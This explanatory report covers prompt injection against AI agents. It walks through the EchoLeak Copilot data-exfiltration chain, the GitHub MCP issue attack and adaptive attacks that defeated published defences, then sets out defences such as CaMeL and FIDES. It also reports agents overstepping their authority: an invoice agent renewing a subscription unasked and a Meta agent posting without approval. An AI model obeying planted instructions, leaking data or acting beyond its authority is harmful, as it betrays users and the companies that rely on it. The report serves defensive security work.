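Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found a path from an outside email to this internal data and out to an attacker's server. They named it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The table follows *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), which comes from the team that found it, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

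| Step | Defence | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker emails an employee instructions that look like ordinary business requests | A classifier that looks for prompt injection | The text addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot |
| The employee asks Copilot a question, and its search returns the email along with internal documents | Least privilege | Nothing kept an outsider's text apart from internal data in the context |
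| Copilot picks out the most sensitive information and writes it into a web address in its answer | A filter that removes external links | The filter missed a style of link that puts the address on a separate line |
| The address belongs to an image, so the employee's browser requests it without a click | A content security policy | A Microsoft Teams service on its list of approved sites fetched the attacker's address for the browser |
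| The employee reads the answer | Copilot's references to the sources it used | The email asked the recipient never to refer to it, for compliance reasons |

The attack is called "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, but they must ask Copilot a question that brings up the email. Aim's researchers made this more likely by writing a long email with many sections, such as a guide to starting a new job and a guide to taking leave, and repeating the instructions in each. A search on any of these subjects could find a matching passage.

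To get past the content security policy, the researchers first found a SharePoint service that would fetch an outside address, but the employee would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams service would fetch the address without an invitation. As in ForcedLeak, the browser contacted only a site on the approved list, but the data still reached the attacker.

Copilot would have been easy to misclassify under the Rule of Two, had the rule existed. It read outside email and private files, but Reddy and Gujral note that it couldn't send emails on its own. A designer who looked only at its tools might have concluded that it lacked property C. But loading images gave it a way to communicate externally, even though people wouldn't normally describe that as something the agent does.

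Several of the defences relied on recognising bad text or addresses. The classifier was meant to detect text aimed at an AI, and the link filter was designed for links written in the usual way. With the source-to-action procedure, Microsoft could have found the pair "outside email, image in an answer" without predicting how an attacker would word the email or format the link. Microsoft could block that path by loading no images in an answer when the context contains outside email. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping such email separate from internal documents and the user's question, and they accept that Copilot might then ignore some relevant information. Customers could do little themselves, since Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

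Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published the details on 11 June. There was no evidence that anyone had used it against a real victim. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. That seems too strong, because EchoLeak was a demonstration, and Willison's list includes demonstrations of data theft going back two years. Ravia makes the narrower, more defensible claim that EchoLeak was the first such attack on a widely used product to work without specific user behaviour or limits on what data it could take.

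### The GitHub issue attack

In EchoLeak, the attacker had to get past several defences. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack in which every tool did what its designers intended. The user has a public repository, or project folder, on GitHub, where anybody can post an issue, and a private one. The user's agent can work with both through GitHub's official MCP server.

The attacker posts an issue containing instructions in the public repository. When the user asks the agent to look at the open issues there, the agent reads the instructions and fetches information from the private repository. It then puts this information in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository, where anyone can read it.

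Invariant Labs carried this out with Claude 4 Opus and a set of demonstration repositories. The agent revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. By default, the application asked the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

All three parts of the lethal trifecta came from one server. Invariant Labs therefore argues that GitHub couldn't fix the problem by changing the server's code. It suggests limiting an agent to one repository per session. This blocks the path from the private repository to the public pull request, whatever the issue contains, but it also prevents legitimate work across two projects. A malicious issue could still lead the agent to damage the public repository, because that attack requires neither a second repository nor private data.

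Invariant Labs sells software that enforces rules like this one, and it tested the attack on its own demonstration account. These facts give little reason to doubt the path, since each step used an ordinary feature, but they make the demonstration weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed against other agents.

### Harm without dirty input

A list of paths from dirty sources leaves out harm that starts with clean ones. For example, an employee could ask the accounts assistant to pay a fake invoice into the employee's own account. The request is clean by the writer test, so the company has to handle it like other employee fraud, for instance by having a second employee approve new payees.

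The model can also make mistakes, such as adding a zero to an amount or going further than its task allows. OpenAI's guide for companies describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the company's rules, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a contract. Guarding the action works better here than cutting off a source, because a spending limit or an approval step applies whatever caused the payment.

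An agent may also act harmfully without any outsider manipulating it. According to the tutorial site hackernoobtips (2026), an internal agent at Meta posted bad advice on a staff forum without approval in March 2026, and this led to sensitive data being accessible to unauthorised employees for about two hours.

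## How well models and filters resist dirty content

Tracing paths from sources to actions assumes that any dirty text the model reads might steer it. If the model reliably ignored instructions in outside text, the owners of the accounts assistant could leave many of those paths open. Developers have tried to stop planted instructions from working by changing how the model treats outside text and by screening that text before the model reads it. Attacks now fail far more often than they used to, but no developer has a model that ignores every planted instruction. Even a model that did could still treat a false invoice as genuine.

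### Telling the model which text is dirty

The easiest method is to mark the outside text. A developer puts tags around each email and tells the model never to follow instructions between them. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting and uses it alongside other defences, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on that task.

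Marks of this kind are text in the context, and an attacker can write text too. Software can delete exact copies of the real tags from an email, but it can't delete everything a model might mistake for one. An attack can also succeed without fake tags. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes one that beat prompt sandwiching, a defense that repeats the user's request. The attack invented an access policy that required the agent to invite a new person to the company's Slack before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the request didn't help, because the agent treated the invitation as part of that task.

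Developers can also train the model to rank its sources. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a tool's result. They trained a model on examples where the levels conflict and the right response follows the higher one. The hierarchy resembles an integrity ranking, except that the model learns to follow it and no software enforces it. OpenAI still tests whether its models follow the hierarchy.

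StruQ, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, has the application pass instructions and data as separate inputs to a front end, which puts each behind reserved markers and removes any copies of those markers from the data. Chen and colleagues trained the model on examples with commands planted in the data, so that it would learn to follow only the instructions. Unlike the fix for SQL injection, which it resembles, StruQ still combines the two inputs into a single sequence of tokens, and only training teaches the model to treat them differently.

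Nasr and colleagues beat StruQ with a fake system message. In it, they wrote that the "output pipeline" expected a certain word at the start of the answer, and the model supplied it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains such failures more generally by pointing out that a language model only ever predicts the next token. The model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, so marking and training have to add one.

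### Screening text before the model reads it

A classifier is usually a smaller model that scores each incoming text for signs of prompt injection. If the score passes a threshold, the software withholds the text. A classifier is easy to add because the main model doesn't have to change.

A classifier's threshold is hard to set when most dirty content is harmless. Suppose the accounts assistant's mailbox receives 10,000 emails, of which 10 are attacks, and a classifier catches 9 of the attacks but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless emails. It flags about 109 emails, about 100 of them harmless. A stricter threshold would catch more attacks but also delay more legitimate invoices.

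Some attacks also contain little that a classifier could flag. A detector from the company Protect AI missed a short note about a new policy that required the agent to log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a temporary file. A classifier can't tell whether such a story is true, and the same goes for the restructuring email that fooled ChatGPT. David C is especially wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

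Other detectors monitor what the model does. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool results. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool results, so MELON flags an attack. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it by adding an instruction for any system that was only summarizing the file to ignore the commands, so the harmful call appeared only in the normal run.

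Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat it, the model has presumably followed instructions in the text instead. Nasr and colleagues got past this check by redefining the task. In their example, the user wanted to know whether a text was positive or negative, and the attack presented that judgement as one step in deciding whether the text was spam.

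### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences. Ten deal with prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly with jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules.

Their automated attacks all repeat the same loop. A program proposes attack texts, scores how well each works against the defended model, and uses the best to write the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the most promising texts. In another, the attacking model learns from its successes through reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the attack that seemed most likely to work on each defence.

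| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Mark text or repeat the request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Separates instructions from data | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen the text with a classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens the text with a classifier | 71% |
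| Data Sentinel | Checks for a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how MELON works |

The rows are not a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original test. For example, an attack on StruQ only had to make the model print a phrase, while an attack on MetaSecAlign had to make an agent misuse its tools.

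More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online contest. They found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the contestants together succeeded in all of them. This compares one program with several hundred people, so it is weak evidence of how a single person would do.

The same defences score very differently on a fixed test, which replays prewritten attacks. With AgentDojo's stock attacks, the attack success rate against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching was as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2%. A fixed test can show only that a defence stops those particular texts. If the developers trained on similar texts, the score may improve without the model getting better at resisting new ones. Real attackers also revise texts that fail, and a fixed test doesn't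 include those revisions.

Image recognition researchers faced this problem years earlier. Training a model on a fixed set of manipulated images didn't protect it for long. Nasr and colleagues report that training gave meaningful protection only when researchers generated new attacks against the model as it learned, and only against the kinds of attack they had used.

The researchers assumed plenty of computing power, and against the classifiers their program had access to the detector's confidence score. A fraudster who sends one email and never learns what happened has much less information, so these results don't mean that the email has a 95% chance of working. But many companies use the same few assistants, and a fraudster can open an account on one of them and practise there first.

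### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest, which the security company Gray Swan ran for three weeks with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded.

There were 41 scenarios. In 18 the agent used tools such as email or shopping software, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails. The participant writes part of a marketing email in the inbox and has to use it to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would then miss the deadline without knowing anything had happened.

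A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also scored the agent's final answer, mainly on whether it revealed the attack. An attempt succeeded only if it passed every check that applied.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Harmful actions whose final answer also passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | About 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 42% |
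| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 24% |

Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was at 4.8%. The Claude and GPT-5 models did notably better than the rest. Dziemian and colleagues found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were generally less robust. This group included SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

The last column is the best available measure of how often an attack stayed hidden, but it is rough. Participants saw the agent's answer before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They probably left out many attempts that the answer revealed, which would make the shares too high. But some scenarios also set other criteria for the answer, so an attack could stay hidden and still fail, which would lower the shares.

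A model can have a low attack success rate and still be vulnerable in many scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but participants succeeded against it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants hadn't run out of attacks when the contest ended.

One attack template told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel for changing its rules. With small changes of wording, it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks on other models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, but none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Fake markers, which delimiters are vulnerable to, were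 among the most effective methods against both the GPT and the Claude models.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they needed. That argument is reasonable for attackers' knowledge but less convincing for their skill, since the average includes beginners' failed attempts and a few participants produced a large share of the successes. An expert who worked on one company for a week might succeed more than 0.5% of the time.

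### Figures from the developers' system cards

A system card is the report on testing and safety that a developer publishes with a new model. Recent cards show fast progress in resisting dirty content, though each figure depends on the test, the number of attempts and whether extra safeguards outside the model were active.

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Gray Swan benchmark results from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. The chance of a successful attack was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026, and its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic has since released two newer models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*,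 2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses a Gray Swan benchmark. With safeguards on, attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Scores are only reliably comparable within a single card. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's under the same benchmark name, so the two tests must differ in their attacks or settings. The cards therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe as Astra.

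OpenAI's benchmark is also a fixed set of 1,810 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from contests held earlier in 2026, before Astra's release. The 8.5% therefore measures how well Astra resists attacks that people wrote for other models. An attacker who targeted Astra itself could probably do better. After the public competition, Gray Swan gave developers the successful attacks on their own models to help them improve.

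Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks on OpenAI's internal test of indirect prompt injection, up from 96.23%. The attacks come from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to find weaknesses. OpenAI also trains its models with GPT-Red, which is closer to what worked in image recognition than training on a collection of old attacks. But this makes the test resemble the training, so the test may overstate how well Astra would resist a different kind of attacker. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes of the earlier GPT-5.6 results that such percentages describe attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a breach at a real company.

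Safeguards can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.8 with reasoning switched on, 31.5% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Safeguards helped much less in a test where Opus 4.6 operated ordinary software through the screen. An earlier VentureBeat article reported that attackers in that test succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. A company therefore needs the figure for the kind of agent it plans to run.

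The most striking recent result is a zero. None of the attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent worked in any of 129 test scenarios, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws the conclusion in its title. Statistically, zero successes in $n$ independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about $3/n$, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 129 scenarios, that is

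$$\frac{3}{129} \approx 2.3\%$$

So attackers might still succeed in one such scenario in 50, even if the test attacks were as good as real ones.

### From one document to a thousand

A small rate per document can add up. If each hostile document has a probability $p$ of steering the agent and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ documents is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

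With a success rate of 0.1% and 1,000 hostile documents, this gives

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

or about 63%. With 100 documents it is about 10%, and with 5,000 it is above 99%. Here $n$ counts only hostile documents, so an agent that reads 1,000 ordinary web pages runs a much smaller risk.

The attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker sends the same text 1,000 times and the model ignores the first copy, it will probably ignore most of the others too. The chance of at least one success is then well below the 63% that independent attempts would give.

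The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan test with strong attacks. The attack success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The rates were probably lower because some scenarios were easy to break and others held however often the attacker tried.

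Dependence can also help the attacker. A person who sees why an attempt failed can write a better one, so $p$ rises as the attempts go on. Different companies also use the same models, so a template that works at one will probably work at others, and successful attacks then cluster in time. A thousand companies might see none for months and then dozens in the week after somebody publishes a new method. An average rate measured before that week would not have predicted the increase.

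David C recommends logging an agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because an attacker will usually need several tries, and a run of failed calls may reveal the attack.

### Whether a low rate is enough

One argument for relying on training is that the expected loss can be small. Suppose the accounts assistant receives 200 hostile emails a year and 0.2% of them work. The company can then expect 0.4 successful attacks a year, or two every five years. If the assistant only summarizes the mailbox and a bad summary costs €100 of staff time, the expected loss is €40 a year, and few companies would give up a useful tool over that. Employees also fall for fraudulent emails, and companies still let them read email.

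If the assistant can pay invoices and a successful attack diverts €50,000, the same rate produces an expected loss of €20,000 a year. This estimate is less trustworthy than the €40. An attacker who finds a text that diverts a payment has a strong reason to send it again and to keep it out of the assistant's report to the staff. The 0.2% rate also comes from a test, and a thief who stands to gain €50,000 will try harder than most people who took part in it.

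David C starts from the second kind of case and describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that nobody can fully fix a language model, so its owners should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage they can do. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

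He sees some value in training and marking, which he classes as ways to "make it harder". He advises putting more effort into safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement, and distrusting any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection. He also repeats a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model handling somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. This is nearly the same as Biba's 1977 rule about programs that read low-integrity data.

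David C fears that language models will repeat the history of SQL injection. SQL injection attacks on websites peaked around 2010, when most sites used databases but few had protected them, and better defaults spread only after a decade of breaches. Language models are now being built into most kinds of software, as databases were built into websites, and this time there may be no complete fix.

He was writing in December 2025, before the results for Opus 5 and Astra, which weaken any suggestion that training has stopped helping. They don't affect his main argument, because a model without a built-in boundary can fail very rarely and still offer no guarantee about the next text it reads. The developers largely agree. OpenAI said in the same month that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5. PYMNTS describes the 1% rate in an earlier Anthropic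 result as a meaningful risk. Dziemian and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, call for defences in the design of the whole system as well as in the model.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about which actions a company can leave to the model's judgement. A company could reasonably let the accounts assistant summarise emails if a person will read the summary beside the originals. Letting it decide whether to pay a new bank account would not be reasonable, even if models scored better on benchmarks, because the money may be gone before anybody notices.

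## Enforcing the distinction outside the model

A company can let a model suggest payments without letting it decide which ones go through. The model proposes a tool call, and ordinary code checks the call's labels before the tool runs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) argues that only code outside the model can guarantee that an agent never takes a forbidden action. Unlike a model, code can record where a text came from so that nothing in the text can change the record.

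The guarantee covers only what the rules forbid. Bhattarai and Vu accept that an agent can still do harm through actions it has permission to take. If the accounts assistant may make payments of up to €500 unchecked, an attacker can ask for €499.

### Two rules for tool calls

Costa and colleagues give two rules for software to check before each tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, calls them "trusted action" and "permitted flow".

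- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a consequential action only if it chose the action and its arguments in a clean context.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only if every recipient may read it.

For a call to tool $f$ with arguments $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, the trusted-action rule requires

$$L(f) \sqcup L(a_1) \sqcup \cdots \sqcup L(a_n) = \text{clean}$$

where $L(f)$ is the label of the context in which the model chose the tool. If $R$ is the set of recipients and $S$ is the set of people who may read the data, the permitted-flow rule requires

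$$R \subseteq S$$

If the company enforces only permitted flow, a dirty ticket could still make the accounts assistant pay a stranger, because a payment need not reveal anything confidential. If it enforces only trusted action, an employee can still have the assistant send the supplier register to an outside auditor. Costa and colleagues assume the employee means to do this, since no outsider influenced the request. A company that wants to prevent this disclosure as well needs both rules.

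For tools that send data, Kolluri and colleagues accept a call that satisfies either rule. An agent that has read a stranger's email can therefore still write to people who are allowed to see everything in its context. The stranger can't use this to leak data to an outsider, but could use it to make the agent send a manager a false message from a familiar sender.

Before allowing a tool call, the software also has to work out what the context's label would be after the call reads its data, and compare that label with the recipients. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it outside the company in a single call. The agent's context contains nothing confidential before the call, so a check of the current label would let the email go.

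### The dual-model pattern

Under the trusted-action rule, an ordinary agent can't pay or send anything once it has opened a stranger's email. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a way around this that lets the agent use the email without its planner reading it. It splits the work between a planner, which has tools but sees only clean data, and a quarantined model, which reads dirty data but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

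If a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the steps are:

1. The controller gives the request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the latest email and names the result `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name, without showing it to the planner.
4. The planner asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
5. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
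6. The planner asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The planner reads neither the email nor the summary. If the email contains an instruction to delete the whole inbox, the only model that reads the instruction cannot delete anything. Willison allows one exception, in which the quarantined model picks a category for a text from a fixed list and the controller shows the planner that category after checking that it is on the list.

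Willison described his own proposal as "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that exposes the planner to dirty text undoes the protection. The user still reads the summary, so an attacker can try to persuade them through it. Willison's example is a message that contains encoded private data and suggests pasting it into a website to get a funny picture.

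In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness in the pattern. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly asks the quarantined model to find the address, then sends the document there. If an attacker has changed the address in the notes, the document goes to the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to change the plan, because the plan already sends a confidential document to whatever address the notes contain.

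### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to deal with this. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. In the example with Bob, the address came from the meeting notes, so it carries the notes' label.

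Each value also carries tags, called capabilities, that record its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policy. A policy for email might allow any known, trusted recipient and require the user's approval for anyone else. If the attacker wrote an address into the notes, the user would then have to approve the email before it was sent there.

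The planner finishes the program before any tool runs, as in *SPA*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting property control-flow integrity. Dirty data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a tool call that the planner didn't write. If the program pays an overdue invoice today and schedules any other, a false date on the invoice can change the payment day, but it can't make the program email the register to anybody.

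The design has a privacy benefit too. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company that provides the planner then sees the request but not the emails.

The difficult part is writing a policy rule for each tool and keeping it up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues list this among the reasons CaMeL doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Willison called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, but said that asking ordinary users to think about security policies made him "deeply nervous".

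### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft published FIDES in May 2025. Its planner chooses one tool call at a time, as in the ordinary agent loop, instead of writing a whole program in advance. FIDES hides a result only if showing it would make the context dirtier, so the planner can read an entry in the supplier register directly. If a tool returns an email with a clean sender address and a dirty body, the planner sees the address and a variable name in place of the body.

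The planner can do three things with a variable. It can pass the variable to another tool, and FIDES fills in the content just before the call. It can query a quarantined model about the content and get the answer as a new variable. It can also inspect the variable, which adds the content and its label to the planner's context. After inspecting an email, the agent is therefore no longer allowed to take most consequential actions.

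Because each argument has its own label, a policy can treat arguments differently. A company might require a message's recipient to be clean but allow dirty text in the body. The agent could then send a search result to a colleague the user named, but not to an address taken from the search result.

### Paying an invoice

Suppose an employee asks the accounts assistant to pay the latest invoice from Brandt, a paper supplier, and to email a summary to a manager. The company has sent Brandt a purchase order for €1,840. With hidden variables, the payment could go like this:

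| Step | What happens | What the planner sees | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent looks up Brandt in the supplier register | The whole entry, including the bank account | Clean |
| 2 | The agent looks up the purchase order | The whole order | Clean |
| 3 | The agent fetches Brandt's latest email | `#email_0` | Dirty |
| 4 | The quarantined model extracts the amount and the account number | `#amount_0` and `#account_0` | Dirty |
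| 5 | Ordinary code compares both with the register and the order | "Match" or "no match" | Dirty, but with only two possible values |
| 6 | If they match, the agent pays the account in the register | The result of the payment | Depends on the policy for step 5 |

The account number from step 4 is still dirty. Even if the quarantined model copied it perfectly and software confirmed that it has the right number of digits, the account could belong to a thief. The payment tool should therefore refuse any account number that comes from `#account_0`.

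If the account number on the invoice matches the one in the register, the agent can use the register's copy, which is clean. If it doesn't match, the agent stops and tells the employee, who can phone Brandt on a known number. The company could skip the comparison and always pay the registered account, but then it would send money to an old account whenever a supplier had really changed banks.

The amount is harder to check because the final figure appears only on the invoice. The company can reject any invoice that exceeds the value of the order. Somebody who altered a €1,500 invoice could still raise it to €1,840, but the extra €340 would go to Brandt.

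The employee named the manager, so the recipient of the summary is clean. The text of the summary is dirty, and it might include a false claim that Brandt has moved to a new bank. The permitted-flow rule doesn't block that claim, since the manager is allowed to read everything in the summary. The email should at least show which statements came from the supplier.

A request to pay every invoice due this week needs more care. If the agent works through the mailbox, outsiders decide how many payments it attempts and to whom. The agent is safer working through the company's own list of open orders and looking for an invoice for each one.

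### Endorsement

In step 5, the planner receives a single fact that depends on dirty data. A strict trusted-action rule would then block the payment. FIDES lets a company make an exception by endorsing answers with few possible values. Each answer's label includes its type, so a policy can set different rules for a dirty yes-or-no answer and dirty text.

An answer with $n$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information from whoever controls it:

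| Answer | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight categories | 8 | 3 |
| The 18 digits that identify a German bank account | $10^{18}$ | About 60 |
| 200 characters of text, from a set of 64 | $64^{200}$ | 1,200 |

A yes-or-no answer is too short to contain an instruction. Even ten of them have only 1,024 combinations, and the planner writes the questions, so the meaning of each answer is fixed in advance. In a 200-character answer, an attacker has room to write an instruction to the planner.

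Counting the bits in an answer shows how much room it has for an instruction, but not how much harm a false answer could do. Kravchenko and colleagues limit answers to a fixed set, but point out that an attacker can still cause a false choice within it. A false "yes" could release a payment, as with the false delivery ticket. An account number is too short to hold an instruction, but a false one could redirect a payment. Before endorsing a type of answer, a company should ask what would happen if an attacker chose the answer.

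The comparison in step 5 passes this test fairly well. An attacker who causes a false "no match" delays a payment. To cause a match, the attacker has to write Brandt's real account number on the invoice, which sends the money to Brandt.

Summarizing an email doesn't clean it, even if the summary is much shorter and a separate, quarantined model wrote it. That model may follow an instruction in the email to repeat the attack in its summary, or to leave the summary empty. For this reason, Willison warns that the quarantined model's output is as dangerous as its input. Under the joining rule, the summary keeps the email's label.

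The decision to endorse a value also has to come from a clean context. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents in which a value stays dirty if dirty data led the program to endorse it. Otherwise, an outsider could get the agent to endorse an invoice by writing "finance has approved this invoice" in a ticket. Endorsing a value in this language also does not change its confidentiality, so a password that a trusted person has verified remains secret.

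Some systems let a model decide on such exceptions. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model compares a proposed output with the protected records and answers either SAFE or BLOCKED. The paper reports very low leakage, and the narrow question probably helps, but a wrong SAFE answer releases the data. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a classifier can only block an action or send it to a person, so it can't permit anything the rules forbid. That is better for payments, because a false alarm takes an employee a minute to clear, while the company can lose the whole payment if a model wrongly approves it.

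### Tasks that need sight of the data

How much an agent can do with hidden data depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls would complete it whatever the data turned out to be. If $D$ is the set of possible states of the data and $T(d)$ is the set of call sequences that complete the task when the data is $d$, the condition is

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} T(d) \neq \varnothing$$

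A task is data dependent if no such sequence exists. The planner then needs information from the data before it can choose the next call.

Forwarding Brandt's latest invoice to a manager is data independent, since the agent makes the same calls whatever the invoice contains. Sending the manager a summary of this week's tickets is also data independent, although the agent needs a quarantined model to write the summary. Reducing a payment if a ticket reports broken goods is data dependent, because whether the agent should change the payment depends on what the tickets say.

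Data-dependent tasks are harder to secure because an outsider legitimately influences what happens. The software can reduce that influence to a single answer, but it can't remove it without making the task impossible. In Costa and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. FIDES gets a yes or no from the quarantined model and passes it to the planner. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details, and the planner sends them to the calendar without seeing them. Anyone who can email the user can still put a false meeting in the calendar.

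Some tasks leave even less to enforce. If the employee asks the assistant to "do whatever Brandt's email asks", the choice of tools depends on the email, and no short list of answers will cover every reasonable request.

### FIDES in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025, using GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. A defence that asks the model to discard unnecessary tools at the start of a task let 20 through. With policy checks on, no attack succeeded against FIDES.

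Costa and colleagues reached that zero by reviewing the three attacks that AgentDojo's scoring counted as successful and rejecting all of them. Across the agents they tested, the scoring sometimes counted an attack as successful after the policy had blocked the call, and sometimes counted one that changed the wording of an answer but not what the agent did. A company that cares about false summaries might count the second kind as a success.

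With the same checks on, no attacks succeeded against the basic agent either, so the hidden variables don't explain the improved security. Their purpose is to let the agent finish more work under the rules. The table shows benign utility with GPT-4o.

| Environment | Data-dependent tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 5% | 75% | 37% | 59% |
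| Travel | 10% | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 44% | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 43% | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks and the basic agent with checks about 42%, the 8% advantage that Costa and colleagues report. With no protection, the basic agent completed 84%. FIDES did worse than the basic agent with checks on travel tasks because the policy allowed many travel tools in a dirty context, so the checks didn't lower the basic agent's completion rate there, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables in FIDES.

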